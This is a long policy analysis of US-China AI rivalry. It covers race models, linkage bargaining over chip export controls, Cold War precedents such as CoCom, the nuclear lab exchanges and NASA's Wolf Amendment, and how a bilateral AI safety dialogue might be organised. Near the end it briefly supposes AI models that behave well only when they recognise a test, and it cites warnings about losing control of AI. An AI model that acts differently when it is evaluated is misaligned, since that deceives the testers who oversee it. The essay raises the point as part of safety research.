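Economists and philosophers have used simple mathematical models to study the effect of a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

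A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. Enmity of 0 means that it doesn't mind who wins, and enmity of 1 means that the rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety of the leader = lead ÷ enmity

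Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, so that the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 0.2 chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the follower would gain by overtaking it.

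With a lead of 0.45 the leader could afford a safety level of 0.75, which is roughly Anthropic's argument. But if the measures that widened the lead also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, safety would fall back to 0.5. McGuire and Anthropic concentrate on the lead and Triolo on the enmity, and the formula gives both equal weight. (Ding cites this paper to support his doubts about a large American lead, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, not the distance between them.)

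The model describes how carefully the teams build AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come closer to the question of a treaty by asking when two states would each prefer to pause. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. If its rival is pausing, a state will pause too when the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1, reaches this threshold:

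threshold = W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The safety level of a racing state, s, is 0.85. B is the boost from racing, and P is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The table applies the formula with B at 1.5, which corresponds to fairly low uncertainty about the technology.

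| Lead | Winner's advantage | Leader pauses if a catastrophe costs at least | Follower pauses if a catastrophe costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | any cost | 1.65 |

A wider lead makes the leader much more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway and gains little by taking risks. It makes the follower less willing, because the follower will probably lose if it avoids risks. If defeat is less bad, as in the last row, the follower's threshold falls most of the way back.

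This counts against the idea that China would cooperate more as it fell behind. If China feared American domination more, W would rise, and so would China's threshold. McGuire could reply that he means a negotiated deal that would also limit the United States, whereas states in the model can only race or pause. The model also treats the harm from a catastrophe as fixed and the same for both states. A frightening demonstration of American AI might raise Beijing's estimate of that harm enough to change its choice.

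The side in the lead is also tempted to take risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. Secrecy also makes an agreed slowdown harder to maintain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the delay before rivals can observe a company's internal progress. A longer delay lets the company build a bigger lead before anyone responds, so it gains more by breaking the agreement.

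### Joining two issues

Mallaby's proposal depends on a different body of theory, about linkage, which Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Governments often reject an agreement that would leave them better off in total because one of them would lose by it, and they seldom compensate each other in cash. A concession on a second issue can compensate the loser instead. This works when each side gives up something that the other values more highly. James Sebenius showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can also destroy a possible deal, for example by bringing in a dispute that the two sides can't settle.

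An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to chips. Suppose a pact would make both countries hold back their most dangerous models. Beijing would gain 4 points from American restraint but lose 6 from its own, a net loss of 2, so it refuses. Washington would gain 7 from Chinese restraint and lose 3 from its own, a net gain of 4. Looser chip controls would gain Beijing 4 points and lose Washington 2, so Washington won't offer them for nothing. If the two governments combine the pact and the looser controls in one deal, each comes out 2 points ahead. If Washington instead thinks it would lose 5 points from looser controls, the combined deal would leave it 1 point behind, and there is no agreement.

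Beijing must also prefer obeying the pact to cheating on it. It will obey if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would then lose, is at least as large as what it would give up by obeying. The next table also uses invented numbers and compares cases that differ in the size of the American lead, China's fear of American systems and the way Washington delivers the chips.

| Invented situation | Value to China of an honest deal | What China loses if caught | Cost to China of obeying | Chance of getting caught needed |
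|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-month lead, little fear, no chips | −2 | 4 | 6 | No chance is high enough |
| 24-month lead, great fear, catching up looks hopeless | +5 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 24-month lead, little fear | −1 | 2 | 3 | No chance is high enough |
| 24-month lead, great fear, limits would lock China into second place | −1 | 8 | 9 | No chance is high enough |
| 8-month lead, little fear, chips in instalments | +2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
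| 8-month lead, little fear, all the chips at the start | +2 | 4 | 6 | No chance is high enough |

McGuire's plan succeeds in the second row, where China is frightened of American AI and has little hope of catching up. With the same American lead, it fails if Chinese leaders don't find American AI very threatening, or if they think the limits would make China permanently inferior. Mallaby's trade can succeed with today's lead, but only if Washington delivers the chips gradually and has a 75 percent chance of catching any cheating. If Washington hands over all the chips at the start, Beijing has too little to lose by cheating. In the rows where keeping a deal would leave Beijing worse off than having no deal, it could still gain by signing and then cheating, which McGuire expects it to do now.

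A wide lead might also weaken American interest in a deal. If Chinese AI were so far behind that Washington would gain only 2 points from China's restraint but still lose 3 from its own limits, Washington would be the one to refuse. McGuire assumes the United States would still accept limits once it had the lead that made China want them.

### Which claims can the record test?

Triolo claimed in 2025 that American policy would rule out an international safety regime. That claim is too broad to have been fully tested, but the Lima statement and the incident channel disprove a stronger version, that controls prevent any agreement on AI risk. Neither the statement nor the channel limits what China can develop, whereas the pact that McGuire or Mallaby wants would.

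McGuire's main prediction has not been tested. No estimate from May 2026 or later puts the American lead anywhere near 18 months, and neither government has agreed to limit the training of its models at any size of lead. A test would require years of tighter controls, and if he were wrong, those years would have added to China's grievances.

No one has tried offering looser chip controls in exchange for cooperation on AI safety, either. When Washington loosened its controls on the H20 and H200, it asked for other things in return. The order of events around the H200 decision proves little. BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, and China agreed to AI talks in May. Someone who favours looser controls could say that the concession helped, while Bessent credits American strength. The trade truce and the release of Mythos also came before the May agreement. The public record isn't enough to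 separate their effects, and only Chinese officials know what they would have conceded under more or less pressure.

Xiao's advice about timing is easier to check because it concerns recurring events. Officials met in September, during a lull in new chip controls, but no meeting is publicly known to have followed the remote-access rule in November. That fits her warning, but it is a single comparison, and the presidents met anyway. If the dialogue continues, a few more rounds would show whether officials meet less often, or discuss less, soon after a new restriction.

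## Have rivals talked about dangerous weapons while under embargo before?

The United States and China have held too few official talks on AI to show whether such talks can last, but Washington has negotiated with rivals during embargoes before. The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc ran alongside three decades of nuclear arms talks. In the 1990s American nuclear weapons scientists worked with their Chinese counterparts while Washington guarded its warhead designs. Since 2011 an American law has kept NASA from most dealings with China, although both countries have spacecraft to protect. All three cases involved both technology denial and talks, so they can show what happens to talks during an embargo but not how often an embargo prevents them.

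### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in January 1950 and closed in 1994. CoCom rested on an informal agreement and could not punish members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A member could sell an embargoed item only if every other member approved an exception.

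The State Department led the American side of the list reviews. It also chaired the first committee to consider exceptions, which had members from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury and took advice from the CIA. State and Defense officials also worked on arms control.

The list was longest during the Korean War, with 285 items in January 1952. By July 1958 CoCom had cut it to 118.

| Years | Embargo | Nuclear talks |
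|---|---|---|
| 1958–1965 | List grows from 118 items to 161 | Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 |
| 1969–1972 | List barely changes, but yearly exceptions rise from $19 million to $124 million | First strategic arms agreements (SALT I), 1972 |
| 1974–1979 | Yearly exceptions reach $214 million in 1977 | Outline of a second agreement, 1974; SALT II signed, 1979 |
| 1980–1983 | No more exceptions for the Soviet Union | Talks on medium-range missiles, 1981, and long-range ones, 1982; Soviet walkout, 1983 |
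| 1985–1987 | Revised list adds chipmaking equipment, robotics and software | Talks resume, March 1985; treaty on medium-range missiles, 1987 |

These figures are rough. Two researchers estimated the length of the lists from published national lists and interviews, and a single entry can cover one machine or a whole class of machines. The exceptions include sales to other communist countries, and the dollar values are not adjusted for inflation.

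Even so, the embargo and the talks had no simple relationship. The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the embargo list was probably growing slightly. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions for Soviet buyers, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. In 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years to tighten the system further.

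Soviet negotiators still went to Geneva to discuss missiles. They walked out in November 1983 because new American missiles were arriving in Western Europe, and returned in March 1985, a month after CoCom's ministers confirmed the stricter list. In December 1987, while those controls were in force, the two sides signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

### Did Moscow make arms talks depend on trade?

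In January 1975 the Soviet Union had a good opportunity to do so. A 1972 trade agreement had promised it the ordinary tariffs that most countries received. Senator Henry Jackson then led Congress in passing the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which tied those tariffs, and American government credit, to freer emigration from the Soviet Union, especially for Jews.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated a compromise with Jackson under which the President could waive the restriction for an initial 18 months if he had assurances that emigration would become easier. Jackson proposed a minimum of 60,000 visas a year. Moscow refused these terms. According to papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill*, it objected that the 1972 agreement had set no such conditions and that the new ones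 interfered in Soviet domestic affairs.

Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller had lunch with Ambassador Dobrynin at the Soviet embassy on 15 January, the day after Washington announced the refusal. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1975) records that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had sent a message urging progress in every other part of the relationship. Both Americans agreed. Kissinger expected an agreement on strategic weapons to be the main result of Brezhnev's planned visit to the United States that year.

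The arms talks continued. The *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), reproduced by the Atomic Archive, called for negotiators to return to Geneva in January 1975. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that SALT II was on the agenda when Kissinger met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in February. Brezhnev never made the visit, and the treaty wasn't signed until 1979, but the main obstacles were disputes over which weapons to count.

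Kissinger was keener than Brezhnev to suggest a connection between the trade dispute and the rest of the relationship. He told Dobrynin that he would leave the public unsure whether one might damage the other, so that Congress would feel the consequences of its vote. At the time he was both secretary of state and national security adviser, and was planning trade measures and an arms agreement for the same summit.

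This is good evidence that Moscow did not make arms talks conditional on trade in 1975, but Jackson–Vanik withheld lower tariffs and credit, not technology. Dobrynin was also writing a secret report for Moscow and may have exaggerated how well he handled the lunch, though he had little reason to invent a message from Brezhnev. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its Soviet documents describes both governments trying to exploit connections between issues, so Moscow was not opposed to linkage in general.

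Washington sometimes dealt with trade and arms together. After the invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II around the time he tightened the embargo. At Malta in December 1989, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to press ahead with strategic arms talks, and Bush also offered ordinary tariffs, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He still tied the tariffs to a Soviet emigration law, not to missiles, according to a White House fact sheet.

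The closest Cold War precedent for trading chips for safety involved China. According to a Phenomenal World review of a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, President Reagan offered China more high-technology trade if it stopped spreading missiles in the Middle East. The value of approved American export licences for China had already risen from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion by 1985. China was then a useful partner against the Soviet Union, so Reagan could offer it technology at much less political risk than an American president could today.

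### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Chinese weapons scientists began to seek out their American counterparts around the time the two countries established full relations in 1979. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives a detailed account of what followed, but not a neutral one, because Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the formal programme.

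In 1990 five Americans, three of them linked to intelligence analysis, toured Chinese weapons sites, including the test ground at Lop Nur. According to the American Foreign Service Association, what American visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons.

In July 1994 the State Department approved regular contact between three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The Chinese scientists were interested in lasers, shock waves, accelerators and computational physics, but Washington limited the programme mainly to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It withheld classified weapons information and had earlier refused a Chinese request for help with warhead locks.

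Six agencies supervised the work: the State, Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Several also had a say over exports. Hecker found the supervision stifling and thought the Americans lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers because of it.

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the projects from Sandia's side. The largest, near Beijing in the summer of 1998, demonstrated how to guard and account for nuclear material. China provided the vault, the material and the measuring equipment, and the Americans provided sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. In another, scientists compared computer models that trace airborne material back to its source, which can help detect a secret nuclear test.

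One subject was export control itself. In August 1997, 18 people travelled 28 hours from the Academy's main site to Beijing for a workshop on how American weapons scientists help their government decide which exports to control. The Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear weapons technology the same week.

China also withheld information. The institute that had run its nuclear tests declined a joint study of seismic signals from mining because the data might have helped the Americans work out the size of past explosions.

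### The Cox Report

In the summer of 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate claims that two American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee then investigated the weapons laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. In its public report of 25 May 1999, the committee accused China of stealing information on the W88 and six other warheads. China denied it, and its Foreign Ministry said the country had "no policy of stealing", according to the Arms Control Association.

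The Cox report also presented the laboratory exchanges as a danger. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* replied that the exchanges had been under elaborate controls from the start and were only beginning to produce benefits. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee had not weighed the alleged losses against U.S. gains.

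Hecker cites an expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and had probably sped up its later work as a result. But the panel thought China had used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones, and it warned against ending scientific contact. The programme's joint projects began in 1997, so they cannot have been the source of what the informant revealed in 1995. Earlier visits could in principle have been, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

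The exchanges stopped anyway. Congress and American agencies strongly discouraged contact, and China cut its ties with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The report was probably not the only cause. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China had suspended arms control talks with the United States.

The attempt to restart the programme suggests that the report itself did lasting damage. In late 2003 the Energy Department wrote that it was willing to resume. General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's weapons programme, wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official in charge, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian would not compromise, because the Chinese public had come to believe that their country's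 weapons scientists had succeeded by theft. In 2014, Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still proposing to resume the exchanges with less sensitive subjects.

Much of the practical work continued through civilian and unofficial channels. American laboratories worked with a Chinese civilian institute on protecting nuclear material, and helped secure radioactive sources near the 2008 Beijing Olympics venues. After Hecker moved to Stanford University, he met Chinese weapons scientists again at unofficial workshops on nuclear terrorism and North Korea. He thinks these contacts made Chinese nuclear sites safer, but he doesn't know how much the military sites improved.

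Hecker's account also supports critics of the exchanges. He believes China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained scientists and tied computer models to experiments, and that the Academy later rebuilt itself on similar lines. If so, contact could strengthen a rival's weapons programme without any leak of classified data. But ending contact did not isolate the Academy, which had also worked with Russia's weapons laboratories since the early 1990s and was still doing so in 2020.

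### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Unlike CoCom, which restricted goods and technology, the Wolf Amendment restricts contact. Representative Frank Wolf had it written into NASA's budget law in 2011. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies, or to host official Chinese visitors at NASA's facilities, according to the Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*.

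The law allows an exception if the agencies consult the FBI and certify that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology or data and involves no officials responsible for human rights abuses. They must tell Congress and the FBI 30 days beforehand. New Space Economy describes one modest use of this exception, in which China told NASA when and where it planned to land on the Moon, and NASA photographed the site from orbit and published the pictures.

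Broader talks continued through parts of the government that the law does not bind. The Obama administration held separate exchanges with China on space safety and space security, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities*. This preserved some official contact but limited the involvement of the agency that knows most about human spaceflight.

The Wolf Amendment's 30-day notice period is too long for emergencies. *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*, in The Space Review, describes how China postponed the return of three astronauts in early November 2025 because debris appeared to have struck their spacecraft. They came home in another one on 14 November. China may not have wanted NASA's help, but the ordinary exception procedure would have been too slow to arrange it. An incident channel for AI would have the same problem if each warning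 needed its own certificate.

Evidence that the law achieved its aims is hard to find. China built its own space station, and a witness at a hearing reported by The Space Review said that excluding China had not slowed its rise in space. The American Security Project points out that human rights abuses continued, and that the law gives China something to criticise. It also cites Scott Pace of George Washington University, who is more sceptical of repeal and says there is no backlog of projects that NASA wants to pursue with Chinese companies. Repeal looks unlikely. In February 2026, two congressional chairmen pressed NASA on whether it was enforcing the law strictly enough, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

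### How well do these cases fit AI?

The Soviet case is the weakest match. Soviet nuclear forces did not rely on a steady supply of Western computers, and Soviet buyers smuggled in some of what CoCom withheld. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* mentions a semiconductor smuggling operation from 1977 to 1980 and a diversion of VAX computers in 1983. Moscow could therefore negotiate about missiles without settling the embargo first. China's AI laboratories, by contrast, want American chips for the same systems the AI talks cover.

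Missiles also belonged to the governments negotiating over them, whereas companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them. CoCom's members argued mostly about industrial goods and seldom about weapons or nuclear material. They took ten years to agree on which computers to withhold. AI chips fall into the disputed category of industrial goods. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, by a Yale researcher in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes export controls for restricting a technology's users instead of its harmful uses. A safety agreement would have to restrict harmful uses in both countries, including those by companies that have broken no export rule.

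The biggest difference from the Cold War is in what arms agreements and export controls limit. The ceiling on missiles was separate from the embargo on computers, so Soviet negotiators could accept the ceiling while their colleagues evaded the embargo. Any agreement to limit the most powerful AI would probably have to limit computing power, which American controls already restrict, but only for China.

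The laboratory programme is a closer match because its subject was so near to the secrets Washington was protecting. American and Chinese scientists could still hold a workshop on export controls because both governments wanted to keep warhead technology from other countries. The two governments might similarly agree on how to keep a dangerous model's weights from criminals, even while they disagree about chips.

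But that closeness also made the programme easy to attack. The exchanges survived years of restrictions on what the Americans could share, then collapsed when Congress grew suspicious of the contact itself. The organisers had strict controls but could not prove that nothing had leaked. Hecker is reminded of the Cox Report by *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report accusing the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research. American and Chinese officials are already arguing over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets. If investigators suspected that a stolen testing method had passed through the AI dialogue, that would probably endanger the talks more than another chip rule would.

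## Can the same government run the controls and the cooperation?

Several of the American agencies that supervised the nuclear laboratory exchanges in the 1990s also helped decide what companies could export to China. The same overlap exists in AI. The US government has usually tried to keep its controls and its cooperation separate. The Chinese government has often replied that both are part of one relationship, and that a country can't be hostile in some parts of it while being friendly in others.

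### The small yard and the desert

Jake Sullivan set out the American doctrine in an April 2023 speech, reproduced by The American Presidency Project. He defended the "small yard and high fence" as limits on a narrow range of technology that could tilt the military balance. He also said the United States and China should work together on climate change, economic stability, health and food, and had to keep lines of communication open while they competed.

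This is compartmentalisation, and there is a good argument for it. A pandemic or a runaway AI would hurt both countries however bad their relations were, so neither should expect concessions in return for helping to prevent one. If Beijing could trade such help for chips, it would gain a say in American security policy. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, describe the administration's approach as strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence".

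The doctrine is easiest to defend if the yard is small. But Sullivan said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). A government can restrict few goods and still set no limit on the lead it seeks. In October 2024 Sullivan still said that the yard was small and that the administration did not want to expand it needlessly, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). BIS widened the controls again less than two months later.

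Wang Yi gave the best-known statement of the Chinese view in September 2021, in a video call with John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. He blamed Washington for treating China as a threat and a rival, told it to stop "containing and suppressing" China, and objected to "one-way traffic".

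That last complaint is the strongest argument for linkage. Under compartmentalisation, Washington asks for help on the subjects it cares about but says the subjects China cares about are not open for discussion. Linkage also gives Beijing some leverage, since cooperation is one of the few things it can withhold with little harm to itself. Kerry had made progress conditional on separating climate from other disputes, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, had dismissed the idea early on, according to Asia Society.

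Neither government has followed its doctrine consistently. DW reported that China agreed to cooperate on climate change soon after Wang's warning, and the two countries issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow that November. Beijing acted on the warning the following August, when it suspended climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In 2024 it accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons while the chip controls were in force. According to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not a major topic at the Beijing summit of May 2026, but this is only the American account.

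Washington has also linked its technology controls to other negotiations. In November 2023 the Biden administration took a Chinese police forensic institute off the Entity List while it sought Beijing's help against fentanyl. The Trump administration tied sales of the H20 chip to rare earth magnets and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the Busan truce. At other times Washington kept controls and talks strictly separate. ICAS pointed out that the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei in the same month as the Geneva talks.

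These choices reflect bargaining strength more than principle. Washington wanted Chinese help on climate and AI risk without making concessions in return, so it called for keeping cooperation separate from other disputes. It did make concessions when it needed Chinese minerals.

### One official, two jobs

Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation in Geneva, had also helped start the chip controls. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, an article in WIRED, describes a breakfast in 2022 at which Chhabra and a colleague, Jason Matheny, told Alan Estevez that they were planning something big and would need his help. Estevez ran BIS, which issued the October 2022 rules about six months later. He recalled that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" about how broad the controls should be, but not about whether to constrain China.

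Other cases are less clear. Sullivan and McGuire both worked on the controls and on AI policy towards China, but neither government's account of Geneva names them as delegates. The Commerce Department sent officials but didn't identify them. They could have come from BIS or from the part of the department that tests AI models, and the Chinese side would have seen the two quite differently.

The overlap probably helped with expertise, because someone who had worked on the chip rules understood how computing power affects what an AI developer can do and knew which promises Washington would never make. But working on the chip rules did not guarantee knowledge of AI safety. McGuire says Washington sent leading technical experts to Geneva, but Asia Society, in its study of the two bureaucracies, says generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel. It calls this the main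 reason the channel did not outlast the Biden administration. Sullivan's explanation, that the incoming Trump team had little interest, seems at least as likely.

The effect on trust is harder to see. No public Chinese account objects to Chhabra personally, and his work on the controls did not stop Beijing from sending a delegation to meet him, although a year earlier it had refused to let its defence minister, who was under American sanctions, meet his American counterpart. But a Chinese delegate who complained about the controls was talking to someone who had helped write them, and who could hardly present safety as a separate matter. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra later called for further limits on components and servicing for chipmaking machines. A record like his reassures Congress that an official won't concede on chips, but it also gives Beijing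 reason to suspect that AI safety and denying China technology are a single policy.

### Treasury against Commerce

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and his department helped write the rule on remote access. Economic officials, not security officials, discussed the incident channel in September 2026, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

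In November 2026 the Treasury, which negotiates with China, was reportedly keener on export controls than the Commerce Department, which enforces them. The dispute was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer accused of diverting advanced chips to China. (Megaspeed says there is no evidence of such exports.) Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a White House meeting on 5 November why the company was not on the Entity List, and that Lutnick said he would look into it. The Commerce Department denies the conversation took place.

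Their sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. Officials had also repeatedly warned Jeff Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, who replied that the decision was Lutnick's. Commerce had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Other departments sit on the committee that decides on listings, but Commerce leads it, and its reluctance seems to have been enough to stop one.

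On 13 November Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had all wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). He also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, although the administration had allowed sales of the more capable H200 since January.

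Trump did not settle the dispute. On 16 November, as the remote-access rule appeared, he told reporters that one of the two men wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and he understood both sides. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a Washington Post report that Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue more restrictions, and that Lutnick objected each time that this would start a trade war.

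After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent played down the quarrel, telling CNBC that everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne. His remarks left it unclear whether more controls were coming. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes him saying in the same interview that the proper restrictions "are in place". In AsiaOne's longer quotation, he says "we are going to see that" they are in place, which could be a promise of more restrictions.

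None of these accounts mentions anyone in the administration who opposed a control because it might harm the AI dialogue. Fear of a trade war held the controls back. If the accounts describe the debate fairly, no one in it spoke for concerns about AI risk, and Lutnick's caution helped the dialogue more or less by accident.

Congress could undo whatever the two men agreed. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists three measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Bessent can tell his Chinese counterpart what the Treasury plans, but he can't promise that Congress won't change the controls.

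### Those who know and those who decide

Asia Society argues that even governments that want to cooperate on AI will struggle because of an "expertise-authority gap", which it finds in both the US and China. The officials who know how to test advanced models usually can't make policy, and those who make policy can't judge the tests.

| Body | What it brings to a dialogue | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
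| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | The US government's largest store of experience in testing leading models | Power to regulate models or stop a release |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration | Secret tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | A role in most other AI risks |
| US Treasury | Bessent's access to Trump and control of the trade talks | Enough staff, and a history of work on AI |
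| China's Foreign Ministry | Authority to represent China in talks on AI | Technical knowledge, and the rank to direct stronger ministries |
| MOFCOM | Export controls and trade measures | Authority over the military, security and planning bodies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Members that test models and know foreign scientists | Government authority, or any testing of its own |

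CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. An American scientist sent to compare testing methods with Chinese colleagues might therefore work for the department that publishes the Entity List, which includes one of the natural Chinese partners, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CAISI also assesses Chinese models, and Asia Society thinks this ties it to judgements that are sometimes political.

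CAISI's position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. An executive order that month set up a secret benchmark for the hacking skills of advanced models and asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The US and China plan to exchange testing practices, but because the benchmark is secret, American officials may be unable to describe the test that Washington takes most seriously.

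China's visible negotiators, the Foreign Ministry and MOFCOM, have a similar problem because they can't tell the armed forces or the internet regulator what to do. Chinese researchers also argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it. The argument is scientifically reasonable, but US officials tend to hear it as another request for American technology.

Asia Society claims that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" when it lacks capable agencies behind it, but not that better bureaucracy would remove the mistrust. Events since May 2026 fit the first claim fairly well. After the Beijing summit, AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* noted that the agenda and the participants were unclear, and six months later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel.

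### How to organise the talks

Most proposals for the dialogue respond to something that has already gone wrong. The most common is to bar export controls from the agenda, so that complaints about chips can't use up the time as they did in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this, and so does McGuire, even though MacCarthy calls the controls a policy of the past and McGuire wants to tighten them as far as possible. MacCarthy and Schonander add the condition that Washington shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to give up open-source models. Without a condition like this, the ban would favour the United States, which imposes most of the controls.

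If complaints about technology controls are kept out of the AI talks, the two governments need another place to raise them. MacCarthy and Schonander would put any talks about controls on a separate track, which could build on the exchange of enforcement information agreed in 2023. Separating them is awkward while the AI dialogue takes place within the trade consultations. Separate agendas would achieve little if the same people handled both, so the AI talks would also need their own leaders.

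MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to pair senior officials with technical experts, which would prevent a repeat of the mismatch between delegations that several Americans described after Geneva. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff. Paul Triolo replied that such rank helps only if both sides also bring people who know AI and cyber operations. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing, as a sign of China's intentions. It thinks biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subjects for experts to start with, because neither government wants third parties to gain such capabilities. Hacking is more delicate because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure.

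Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "parallel" action so that neither government waits for the other to move or asks for a concession first. The two sides would describe the risks they see and the precautions they use, and each would then decide for itself what to adopt. Suppose American testers find a way to detect models that behave well only when they recognise a test. A Chinese laboratory that heard about the method would have its own reasons to use it. Since there would be no agreement to break, nobody would need to verify that it had done so.

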